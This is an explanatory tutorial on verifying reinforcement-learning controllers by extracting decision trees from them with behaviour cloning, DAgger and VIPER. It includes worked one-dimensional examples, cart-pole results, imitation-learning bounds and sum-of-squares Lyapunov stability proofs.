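# Verifying a neural controller through a decision tree extracted from it

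## The controller, the tree and what is to be proved

A controller is a rule that maps the measured state of a system to an action. A thermostat, for example, turns the heat on or off depending on the room temperature. Engineers traditionally wrote such rules as short formulas, and could often prove on paper that the system would settle where they wanted it. Many now train a neural network instead, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts the network towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Researchers in that field call the controller a policy. Such networks can control systems that the classical methods cannot. But a network is a long list of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do in a state that has not been tested.

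One response is to train a simpler model to imitate the network, then analyse that model instead. The simpler model is often a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state to choose an action. A tree used this way is called a surrogate tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted trees from networks with an algorithm named VIPER and then proved stability, safety and robustness properties of the trees. A proof about the tree covers every state in the specified set, whatever the training data were, but the claim that the tree behaves like the network usually rests on comparing the two at a sample of states.

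### Plant, controller and closed loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Its dynamics are the law by which its state changes under each action. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the controller maps the current state to an action, the action changes the state, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. This makes a controller harder to check than, say, an image classifier, whose answers don't affect which pictures it receives next. As Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a controller's small errors can therefore compound over many steps.

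The cart-pole is the standard small test case. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and the controller must keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the usual benchmark version, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, all four start at random values within 0.05 of zero. Each step earns a reward of 1, and an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version).

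Four dimensions are too many for hand calculation, so a one-dimensional plant will serve alongside it:

x' = 1.2x + u

Here x is the deviation from the target, u is the action and x' is the deviation one step later. With u = 0 the deviation grows at every step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and exceeds 6 after ten steps. Suppose also that the motor limits u to between −1 and 1. Then no controller can bring a deviation beyond 5 back to zero, since at x = 5 even the strongest correction gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5.

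### The same task for a network and for a tree

The networks in this field mostly consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result by zero. Two such units are enough to control the one-dimensional plant:

u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1)

This formula reduces to u = −x when x is between −1 and 1. Outside that range the action stays at its limit, which is +1 for x below −1 and −1 for x above 1. Starting from x = 3, the closed loop passes through 2.6, 2.12, 1.54 and 0.85, and each step after that divides the deviation by five.

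A decision tree for the same plant might make two tests. If x ≤ −0.5, the action is +1. Otherwise, the action is 0 if x ≤ 0.5 and −1 if not. From x = 3, the closed loop follows the same path as far as 0.85, then reaches 0.023. The action there is 0, so the deviation grows by a fifth per step and exceeds 0.5 after 17 steps. The next correction moves the state to −0.38, and the deviation starts growing again.

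Trees for the cart-pole can be almost as small. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) shows one with two tests and three leaves, which acts every 0.02 time units. The action is a push to the left if the pole leans left (angle at most −0.014) or is swinging left (angular velocity at most −0.201), and a push to the right otherwise. The tree does not test the cart's position or velocity.

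Both of these trees have a constant action at each leaf. Other trees have a linear formula at each leaf, so the action still varies with the state inside the leaf. On the one-dimensional plant, a tree with borders at −1 and 1 and the leaf formulas u = 1, u = −x and u = −1 reproduces the two-unit network exactly. This exact match is possible because the plant has only one state variable. With two or more, the borders between a ReLU network's linear regions are generally slanted, and a tree whose tests each use one variable can only approximate a slanted border in steps.

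The type of leaf limits what can be proved about a tree. On the plant x' = 1.2x + u, a tree with constant leaves can never bring nearby states to rest at zero. If the leaf that covers small positive deviations outputs zero, those deviations grow. If it outputs any other constant, the next state is about that far from zero. On the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues achieved a perfect reward with two constant leaves, but they used linear formulas at the leaves for their stability proof.

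### Why a tree is easier to analyse

A tree divides the states into finitely many regions, one for each leaf. When every test compares one variable with a threshold, each region is an axis-aligned box, possibly unbounded. Inside a region, the closed-loop equations no longer contain the controller. In the middle leaf of the example tree the closed loop is x' = 1.2x, and in the right-hand leaf it is x' = 1.2x − 1. An analyst can study each region with ordinary tools and then check how the regions join.

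*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies tree controllers and retrains those that fail. It starts with a box of possible states and cuts it along the borders between the tree's leaf regions, which yields at most one smaller box per leaf. These cuts are exact, and approximation enters only afterwards, when the system propagates each box through the dynamics.

A ReLU network is also linear in pieces, but each unit can be on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the pieces have slanted borders. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) recall in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron. No known method solves all large cases of an NP-hard problem quickly. Many networks can still be verified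 directly, which is the subject of the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

A tree does not make the problem easy in every case. Schilling and colleagues proved that checking whether a tree-controlled system reaches its goal and avoids its forbidden states within a bounded time is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for the simplest dynamics. They also point out a drawback of sharp borders, which is that a tree can give very different actions in similar states, whereas a typical network gives similar ones. In the example, the action jumps from 0 to −1 as x crosses 0.5. The advantage of trees is practical and is greatest when the tree is small and the trajectories seldom straddle a border.

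### What a proof can establish

High reward is weak evidence for any of the properties below, because it reflects only the episodes that were run, and each property is a statement about all states in some set.

Asymptotic stability means that trajectories which start near the target stay near it and converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. For the two-unit network, it is the interval between −5 and 5, endpoints excluded. Stability is usually proved with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces it as a generalisation of energy, which a pendulum with friction loses until it hangs still. For the network, V(x) = x² works because every step from a non-zero state inside the interval brings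 x closer to zero.

Practical stability is a weaker property, which requires trajectories to enter a small set around the target and stay there, but not to converge to a point. The three-leaf tree has this property because from any start between −5 and 5 the state enters the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 and never leaves it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves the two claims separately. A solver certifies that trajectories stay in a given set and enter a small ball around the target in finite time, and a local argument proves convergence inside the ball.

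The difference is easy to miss in cart-pole tests. The reward depends only on the pole not falling, so the network and the constant-leaf tree that Bastani and colleagues first examined both earned the full 200, although neither was stable. No controller could have brought the system to rest, because that requires a push of zero and the only actions were full pushes left and right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that a tree distilled from a network succeeded in all 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each, while its action switched rapidly between extremes.

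Given a set of starting states and a set of safe states, König and colleagues call a system safe over a horizon of n steps if, from every start, the state is in the safe set at every step up to n. Suppose the three-leaf tree can start anywhere between −5.1 and 5.1, and a state is safe if it lies within 6 of zero. The system is then safe for 12 steps and unsafe at the 13th, because the controller cannot bring the state back from 5.1, and the state takes 13 steps to leave the safe set. A ten-step proof, the length that Bastani and colleagues obtained for the cart-pole, would be correct here but would not reveal the failure. Among the cart-pole trees that König and colleagues tested, none with near-maximal reward passed verification for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Passing verification proves that a tree is safe over the horizon tested, but a safe tree can fail because the method overestimates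 the set of states the system can reach.

Bastani and colleagues note that "robustness" has different meanings in machine learning and control theory. In machine learning, it usually concerns a single decision. They call a controller ε-robust at a state if its action stays the same when every measured variable changes by up to ε. The largest such ε is the pointwise robustness at that state. At x = 2, the example tree has a pointwise robustness of 1.5, the distance to the border at 0.5.

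In control theory, robustness is a property of the closed loop, meaning that the system still does its job under outside disturbances or when the model is somewhat wrong. If a gust adds up to 0.1 in either direction at every step, the three-leaf tree still brings back every state within 4.5 of zero, but the state settles between −0.7 and 0.7 instead of −0.6 and 0.6. If there is no gust but the true growth factor is 1.25 rather than 1.2, the limit of recovery drops from 5 to 4. Tedrake works through both types of uncertainty in one dimension and finds the same pattern. An uncertain coefficient shrinks the region of attraction, and an unknown constant push moves the resting point, so one can prove at most that the state stays within a set.

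Neither sense implies the other. At x = 4.2, a measurement error of almost 3.7 leaves the tree's action unchanged, yet with a growth factor of 1.25 the state diverges. At x = 0.51, an error of 0.01 can change the action, but this hardly matters because either action leaves the next state within 0.62 of zero.

### From the tree to the real system

A proof of one of these properties for a surrogate tree is informative about the real plant, with the network in control, if four conditions hold.

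1. The proof is sound. The argument, and any software that carries it out, covers every state in the set it names.

2. The tree matches the network. Fidelity, the usual measure, is the share of sampled states on which the two choose the same action. The worst-case gap is the largest difference between their actions over a whole set of states. Between −5 and 5 the three-leaf tree and the two-unit network agree on 80% of states drawn evenly, and their worst-case gap is 0.5, half of the strongest action available.

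3. The model matches the plant. A proof concerns the equations that somebody wrote down. For the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved stability for a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

4. The states met in operation lie in the set that the proof assumed. How often each state occurs when a particular controller runs in a particular environment is the state distribution, and a difference between the distribution used for extraction and testing and the one met in operation is a distribution shift. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the related point about tests in simulation, whose conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled operating conditions represent and cover the real ones.

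## Extracting the tree from the network

To extract a tree, a program collects states, computes the network's action in each, and passes the state-action pairs to a tree-learning algorithm, usually CART (classification and regression trees, from 1984). CART starts with a single leaf, tries every variable and threshold as a test, and keeps the test that best separates the actions. It then repeats the search inside each new leaf until the tree reaches a size limit. Because CART never revisits an earlier test, the tree it finds is rarely the best of its size. Extraction methods differ mainly in which states they collect and how much weight they give each one.

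### Imitating the network on its own trajectories

The obvious approach is to collect the states the network visits when it runs and train the tree on them. This is called behaviour cloning, and the plant x' = 1.2x + u shows how it can fail. Suppose every recorded episode of the two-unit network starts between 0 and 3, and an engineer rounds the network's actions to −1, 0 or 1 because each leaf of the tree outputs a constant action. The network never overshoots zero, so the data contain no negative states. A tree with one test fits the data perfectly by outputting 0 if x ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise.

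From x = 3, this tree follows the same path as the three-leaf tree of the previous section until a push sends the state to −0.38. The tree agrees with all of its training examples, but none of them lies below zero, and the tree's action there is 0. Fifteen steps later the state is −5.8, from which no controller can recover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in an episode and J(π) the expected total cost of a controller π, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Write π* for the expert, which here is the network. If the imitator errs in a share ε of the states that the expert visits, then

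J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which a first error can occur, and the other is the number of steps it can spoil afterwards. Over 200 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand can increase the total loss by as much as 40, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound. In some problems the extra loss does grow with T².

More data of the same kind does not always help. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller on a human driver's laps, and it fell off the track as often when trained on 20 laps as when trained on a few. The laps were all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one.

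*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) later proved a more favourable bound for behaviour cloning. When the expert is deterministic and training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a low probability for the expert's action, the bound does not grow with T. The gap between the imitator's and the expert's distributions of trajectories then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The gap can shrink to zero only if some candidate policy matches the expert, and a small tree generally cannot match a network. In the example above, recording more episodes that start between 0 and 3 would never have added a negative state to the data.

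Some work still uses plain imitation even when the goal is verification. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, runs CART on 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes.

### DAgger: collecting the states the tree visits

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round trains a tree by plain imitation of the network. In each later round, the program runs the latest tree, records the states it reaches, labels them with the actions the network would take there, and trains a new tree on all the data collected so far. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that does best in validation. The network can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, which stops a poor first tree from filling the data with states that a better one would never reach.

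A second round is enough for the one-dimensional plant. The failed run from x = 3 passes through −0.38, −0.45, −0.54 and on to −5.8. The network's rounded action is 0 in the first two of these states and 1 in the rest, so CART adds a border near −0.5, which gives essentially the three-leaf tree.

After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller in the kart game never fell off the track. DAgger requires an expert that can label any state on demand, which is tedious for a human driver but trivial for a network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods by distilling networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees. DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots. The small policies almost always matched their networks on the classic tasks, but on average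 did worse than the networks on the robots and on Atari games.

DAgger's trees tend to be large. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) applied DAgger to job scheduling because a tree trained once did not resemble the network well. Five rounds addressed that, but the paper describes DAgger's trees as "normally huge". One reason is that DAgger with an ordinary error count weights every disagreement with the network equally, so the tree uses leaves on states where the choice of action hardly matters.

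### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

VIPER adds a weight to each state, calculated from two functions that many reinforcement learning methods already compute. V(s) is the expected total future reward when the network chooses every action from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and the network chooses every later action.

1. Start with an empty dataset and make the network the current controller.
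2. Run the current controller for M episodes and pair each visited state with the network's action there.
3. Add these pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a training set from the whole dataset, picking each pair with probability proportional to V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).
5. Train a tree on this draw with CART, make it the current controller, and return to step 2 until there are N trees.
6. Return the tree that performs best in cross-validation.

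For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used N = 80 and M = 10. The resampling in step 4 has the same effect on average as multiplying each error by its weight, and it does not require changing CART.

The weight is the reward that would be lost by taking the worst possible action. Suppose that each step on the one-dimensional plant earns a reward of 1 if x is within 6 of zero. At x = 4.2, a full push away from zero leads to 6.04 and loses all later reward, so the weight is large. At x = 0.3, the same mistake leads to 1.36 and the network recovers without losing any reward, so the weight is zero.

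The weight is zero for every state within 3.33 of the target, because even the worst push leaves the state within 5. VIPER would then train only on states farther from the target, where one test near x = 0 separates the two actions. This gives a two-leaf tree that gets full reward, but it pushes at full strength on every step, so the state keeps moving between about −1 and 1. A tree intended for a stability proof therefore needs a reward that penalises distance from the target. For their own stability proof, Bastani and colleagues imitated a classical controller that minimises a quadratic cost, rather than a network.

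The argument for weighting rests on an example in which the policy that agrees more often with the best policy performs worse. A corridor has nine positions on either side of the start. A door at the eighth position on the left leads to a reward of 30, the right-hand end gives slightly less, say 29.5, and the left-hand end gives nothing. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with it everywhere except at the door and earns 0, whereas one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns 29.5. Counting errors ranks the always-left policy higher. Scoring by V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), the reward lost by the action the policy takes, correctly ranks the always-right policy higher.

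VIPER's weight only approximates that quantity. It uses the worst action instead of the tree's own, so that VIPER can compute it before the tree exists. The difference matters in the corridor example, where an unavailable action ends the episode, so trying a door where there is none loses all the reward. All positions on the way therefore have the same weight, and the weighted error count is still lower for the policy that earns nothing. The weight is useful when a wrong action can lose a lot in a few states but little in most.

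Many networks have no Q-function because their training adjusts action probabilities directly. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the network's probability for action a. If the network gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.4. The substitution is justified for a policy that is optimal in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards some randomness and makes actions exponentially less likely as their value falls. For other networks, the weight measures how unevenly the network divides probability among the actions, which can be very uneven even when the choice of action matters little.

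*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead weights each state by the margin between its two highest action scores. This gives the same weight when there are two actions, but can give a very different one when there are three, since a state with two equally good actions and one disastrous one gets a weight of zero.

### The bounds, and why they do not cover trees

DAgger's bound replaces one factor of T by a constant u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards:

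J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

Here π is the best policy found, and ε is the average error of the best single policy in the class, measured on the states visited in all rounds. The O(1) term does not grow with T. If the expert can quickly repair any mistake, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with T. In the cart-pole, however, one wrong push at a bad moment can drop the pole and lose the reward for the rest of the episode, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic.

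Q-DAgger is DAgger with VIPER's weight built into the loss. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + Õ(1)

where ε is now the weighted error and Õ also hides logarithmic factors. The constant u has not vanished, since the weights inside ε can be just as large. The gain is that errors in forgiving states no longer count at the worst-case rate, so the bound stays proportional to T if the policy is accurate where it matters. The required number of rounds grows with the square of T times the square of the largest weight. For a 200-step cart-pole both can be 200, which gives 1.6 billion rounds, constants aside.

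Neither guarantee applies to trees. Both proofs assume a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Such learners exist when the loss is convex in the policy's parameters, as it can be for a linear controller. A tree's loss is not convex, because a small change in a threshold can move a whole group of states to another leaf, and the choice of which variable to test at each node is discrete. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and use CART on the aggregated data as a heuristic. The bounds explain VIPER's design, but the evidence that a particular tree performs well comes from running it.

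### Tree size and reward

The extracted trees often perform well. On Atari Pong, with the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The two-leaf cart-pole tree mentioned earlier has three nodes. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and received a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. A binary tree of that size has 4,879 leaves, and an analyst would have to treat each as a separate region.

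The tenfold saving on Pong may not hold generally. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the original Atari version of the game and found that DAgger and Q-DAgger trees with the same number of nodes scored about equally. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees also tested differences between variables and that they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. In their larger comparison a year later, Q-DAgger was the best method on Atari games.

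Even with weighting, the extracted tree performs worse than the network on some tasks. In the *DiPRL* (2026) experiments, VIPER's tree matched the network on the cart-pole, but it scored 164 to the network's 283 on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and 0.55 to the network's 0.97 on DoorKey, where an agent must find a key and open a door.

A tree can also score higher than its network. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, obtained trees that matched or beat the network on six of seven control tasks. They attribute this to needless complexity in the networks, which divided the states into irregular regions that a small tree smooths over. A higher score is welcome if the tree will run the plant, but it is a warning sign if the tree is a surrogate, because a tree that outperforms the network must act differently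 in some states that affect the score. Someone who only wants a good tree doesn't need a network. The algorithm in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adjusts a tree of at most 16 leaves directly for reward.

### Which states to sample

Engelhardt and colleagues compared three sources of states, each with 30,000 samples. The first was the network's own episodes. The second was random sampling from a box somewhat larger than the range the network visits. The third was a loop much like DAgger. The loop starts with 20,000 states from the network and adds 1,000 from the best tree so far in each of ten rounds. For each source, they trained trees of depth 1 to 10, where depth is the largest number of tests on the way to a leaf. The table gives the smallest depth that solved each task. Oblique tests compare a weighted sum of the variables with a threshold.

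| Task | Network's episodes, oblique | Box, oblique | Tree's episodes, oblique | Tree's episodes, one-variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | over 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | over 10 | over 10 | 7 | over 10 |
| LunarLander | over 10 | 2 | 2 | over 10 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

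Only the loop with oblique tests solved all seven tasks. Samples from the network's episodes can cover the state space poorly. In the pendulum task, a good network swings the pendulum up quickly and holds it there, so most samples are near the upright position and large parts of the state space have none. The loop takes longer to compute, about 2,040 seconds for the cart-pole against 187 for the network's episodes, mostly because every new tree has to run for 100 test episodes.

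The box includes states that cannot occur. For example, the pendulum's inputs include the sine and cosine of its angle, and most pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 are not the sine and cosine of any angle. The researchers could correct for this by sampling the angle itself, but other tasks may have constraints that nobody has noticed. Sampling from the box also records the network's actions in states where training never tested them. In the mountain car task, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the network pushed right throughout a large region that its own episodes never entered, and trees trained on the box copied this behavior.

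Bad labels can affect DAgger too, because it also uses the network's actions as labels in unfamiliar states. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained trees to predict the Q-values of two cart-pole networks that both scored a perfect 500. One network tolerated more noise in its Q-values than the other before its score dropped. Trees that imitated the noise-tolerant network scored between 54 and 75, while trees that imitated the other scored between 15 and 19, no better than random pushes. Some of the worst trees had the smallest prediction errors. Green and Sheppard attribute the low scores to the trees steering into states where the network had no reliable policy.

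When several controllers share a plant, the states each one meets also depend on the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to this case in two ways. The first trains each tree while the other controllers still run as networks. The second runs all the trees together, so that the data contain the states they jointly produce, and it gave better coordination in the paper's tests.

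An earlier method addressed a different shortage of data, which arises because each test in a tree divides the examples, so very few reach the deep leaves. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used active sampling to generate more. Their algorithm fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the recorded states. Before splitting a leaf, it draws new states from the part of this mixture that lies inside the leaf's box, labels them with the controller's actions, and uses them to choose the test. On the mountain car, the tree agreed with the controller in 81.3% of test states, against 78.6% for ordinary CART. They also proved that with enough samples the tree converges to the one the greedy procedure would build from unlimited data, though that tree may still differ from the controller.

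The fitted mixture still describes the recorded states rather than those a tree would reach, a gap that VIPER addressed a year later. But the older work gave an early example of what a tree can expose. Its cart-pole controller, a policy computed on a grid of states rather than a neural network, scored a perfect 200. The extracted tree showed that the controller's action depended on the cart's position, which should be irrelevant to balancing the pole. This was probably because every simulated episode started near the same place, so position and velocity rose and fell together and either could serve as a cue. Such a controller may fail if the cart starts elsewhere.

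### Depth, tests, leaves and features

Deeper trees are more accurate, but each additional level can double the number of leaves, which leaves more regions to analyse. In the multi-agent verification study, trees of depth 15 had about 1,800 internal nodes and trees of depth 20 about 4,200. Pruning removes leaves that do not improve predictions on fresh data. It cut one group of Green and Sheppard's cart-pole trees from 121 leaves to 64 and reduced their median prediction error from 3.3 to 1.2, although their score fell slightly.

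Oblique tests can make a tree much smaller. The LunarLander tree in the table has depth 2 and 31 parameters, compared with 9,797 in the network, while no one-variable tree up to depth 10 solved the task. In their 2024 Atari experiments, Kohler and colleagues allowed tests on the difference between two variables, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. With 64 nodes, their trees matched or beat the network on six of eight games, and no tree restricted to single variables came close. Their trees still failed on two simulated walking robots. Oblique tests also make verification harder, because the leaf regions are no longer boxes and methods that rely on cutting boxes exactly do not apply without changes.

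The choice of leaves involves a similar trade-off. On the one-dimensional plant, three linear leaves match the network exactly. If the outermost leaves output the full push, a tree with constant leaves needs 11 of them to reduce the worst-case gap to 0.1 and 101 to reduce it to 0.01. Each additional state variable can multiply the number of constant leaves, which helps explain the size of the half-cheetah tree. However, standard CART does not fit linear leaves.

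Engineered features let one-variable tests produce slanted borders. If the difference between two positions is an input, a test on it is an ordinary threshold. Too many such inputs can exhaust a computer's memory, and Kohler and colleagues had to remove variables that never change, which reduced the inputs for the game Seaquest from 172 to 54. The multi-agent trees most often tested the distance to the nearest target, one of 50 features. When a tree uses engineered features, its leaf regions are boxes in the space of features, whereas the plant's equations describe positions and velocities. Proving anything about the closed loop therefore requires expressing each feature in terms of the state and working out how it changes from one step to the next.

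## Proving stability from the tree

A two-leaf tree controls the plant x' = 1.2x + u by outputting −1 if x is above 0 and +1 otherwise. It brings every state that starts less than 5 from zero into the interval from −1 to 1 and keeps it there. If x is positive, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is less than x as long as x is below 5. Once x is 1 or less, the next state lies between −1 and 0.2. The same argument holds for negative x with the signs reversed. But the state never settles at zero, because at zero the tree outputs +1, which moves the state to 1.

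Adding one more leaf to the tree makes the state converge to zero from every start within 5 of zero. This middle leaf outputs −0.7x when x is between −1 and 1, and the outer leaves keep the full pushes. In the middle leaf the closed loop is x' = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step. Convergence follows from the function V(x) = x², which drops to a quarter of its value at each step in the middle leaf and also falls in the outer leaves, where each step brings the state closer to zero.

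### What constant leaves can achieve

Trees with constant leaves cannot bring this plant to rest at zero, because a constant action shifts the next state but leaves the growth factor of 1.2 unchanged. In this example, a linear leaf reduces the factor to 0.5.

Control engineers studied this limit long before anyone extracted trees from networks. They call feedback quantized when the controller works with rounded values, because its sensor gives only finitely many readings or its motor has only finitely many settings. Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, found that no control strategy based on rounded measurements makes all trajectories converge to zero. Ordinary linear feedback of the rounded measurements made the closed loop behave chaotically. Fagnani and Zampieri, in *Nested Strategies for the Quantized Feedback Stabilization*, study the equation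 x' = ax + u with a controller that is constant on each of finitely many intervals, as a tree with constant leaves is in one dimension. They show that when a is greater than 1, such a controller can achieve only practical stability.

It can still bring the state very close to zero with few leaves. With a = 1.2 and a starting state between −1 and 1, the controller can push towards zero with a force of 0.2 whenever the deviation exceeds 1/11. The state then enters the interval from −1/11 to 1/11, unless it starts at exactly 1 or −1, where it stays. Inside that interval, the controller repeats the pattern at one eleventh of the scale. Each level uses two leaves and takes about 5.5 steps on average. Three levels and two more leaves to hold the state at the end make eight leaves, which bring the state within 0.00075 of zero.

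In general, each level multiplies the interval's width by (a − 1)/(a + 1), so for a = 3 two more leaves only halve it. Shrinking the interval by the same factor of 1,331 in a single step would take about 1,600 leaves instead of eight. An extraction algorithm is unlikely to find the eight-leaf arrangement by itself, because it chooses thresholds to fit the network's actions, not to shrink an interval.

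Convergence to zero becomes possible again if the rounding can change over time. *Quantized feedback stabilization of linear systems*, by Brockett and Liberzon (2000), changes it with a "zoom" variable. The controller first coarsens its measurement until it can locate the state, then refines it step by step as the state approaches zero. A fixed tree has no such variable because it chooses its action from the current state alone.

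These limits apply only to plants that are unstable without control. For x' = 0.9x + u, a middle leaf that outputs zero lets the state converge by itself.

For a tree with constant leaves on an unstable plant, the right goal is therefore to prove practical stability, which requires a weaker function than a Lyapunov function. For the three-leaf tree from the first section, V(x) = x² is enough, although it rises inside the middle leaf. No state with V at most 0.36 moves to one with V above 0.36, and V falls at every step while |x| is between 0.6 and 5. The state therefore enters the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 and stays there. *Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) shows how to automate the proof that the state stays. The method searches for a function with a separate quadratic formula in each region, together with a level that trajectories starting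 below it never exceed.

### A Lyapunov proof for one leaf

With linear leaves, asymptotic stability is within reach, and the natural place to start is the leaf that contains the target. Bastani and colleagues work in continuous time, where the dynamics give the rate of change of the state, ṡ = f(s, u), instead of the next state. Write f_π(s) for this rate when the controller π chooses the action. A Lyapunov function V must still be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the requirement that it decreases on a set U around zero becomes

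∇V(s) · f_π(s) < 0 for every s in U except zero

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory.

These conditions cannot be checked state by state in a continuous space, and even a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sum-of-squares optimisation avoids the grid when all the functions are polynomials. It relies on the fact that a polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y², is never negative. Standard software can search for such a decomposition by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying it out. The method can miss a proof because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables, since a constraint of degree 8 leads to a matrix with 70 rows in four variables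 and 5,985 rows in 17.

The search has two stages. In the first, the analyst replaces the closed loop near zero by its linear approximation ṡ = As and looks for a quadratic function V(s) = sᵀPs. The matrix P must satisfy, for all s,

sᵀPs − ‖s‖² ≥ 0 and sᵀPAs + ‖s‖² ≤ 0

The left-hand condition keeps V positive away from zero, and the right-hand one makes it fall under the linear approximation.

The second stage returns to the full polynomial dynamics and asks how far from zero the same V keeps falling. It looks for the largest level ρ for which some polynomial λ(s), never negative, satisfies

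λ(s) · sᵀP f_π(s) + (ρ − sᵀPs)‖s‖² ≤ 0 for all s

Wherever V is below ρ and s is not zero, the term with ρ is positive, so the other term must be negative and V must be falling. Where V is above ρ, the term with ρ is negative, and V may rise or fall as long as λ is small enough there. A trajectory that starts with V below ρ can never leave the set of states where V is below ρ, so this set belongs to the region of attraction. The problem stays convex because P is already fixed and the unknowns ρ and λ are not multiplied together.

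A one-dimensional case shows the program at work. Let the plant be ẋ = x + x³ + u and let the leaf output u = −2x, so that the closed loop is ẋ = −x + x³. The linear approximation is ẋ = −x, and P = 1 passes the first stage. With λ = 1, the left-hand side of the second constraint becomes

x(−x + x³) + (ρ − x²)x² = (ρ − 1)x²

This is never positive when ρ is at most 1, so the proof covers every starting state between −1 and 1. That interval is the exact region of attraction, because a state that starts at x = 1 stays there and one that starts beyond it grows.

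The example also shows that the program needs a small correction. Bastani and colleagues write λ as sᵀΛs, which has no constant term. Near zero, the first term then shrinks with the fourth power of the distance, while the term with ρ shrinks only with the square, so no positive ρ can satisfy the constraint. Adding a constant to λ fixes this, and their remark that λ may be a more general polynomial allows it.

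Bastani and colleagues also assume that the leaf's formula has no constant term, but an ordinary regression at the leaf would usually produce a small one. If the middle leaf of the example tree outputs −0.7x + 0.01, the closed loop is x' = 0.5x + 0.01, and the state settles at 0.02 rather than 0. An analyst can either prove convergence to 0.02 or force the constant to zero when fitting the leaf.

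### The cart-pole proof and the controller behind it

Bastani and colleagues applied the method to a cart-pole tree with one test and two leaves, each containing linear formulas. They approximated the dynamics with a Taylor polynomial of degree 5. Solving the second program took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. By their account, this shows that the cart-pole returns to rest from every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. For comparison, they ran a method that checks small cells one at a time. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

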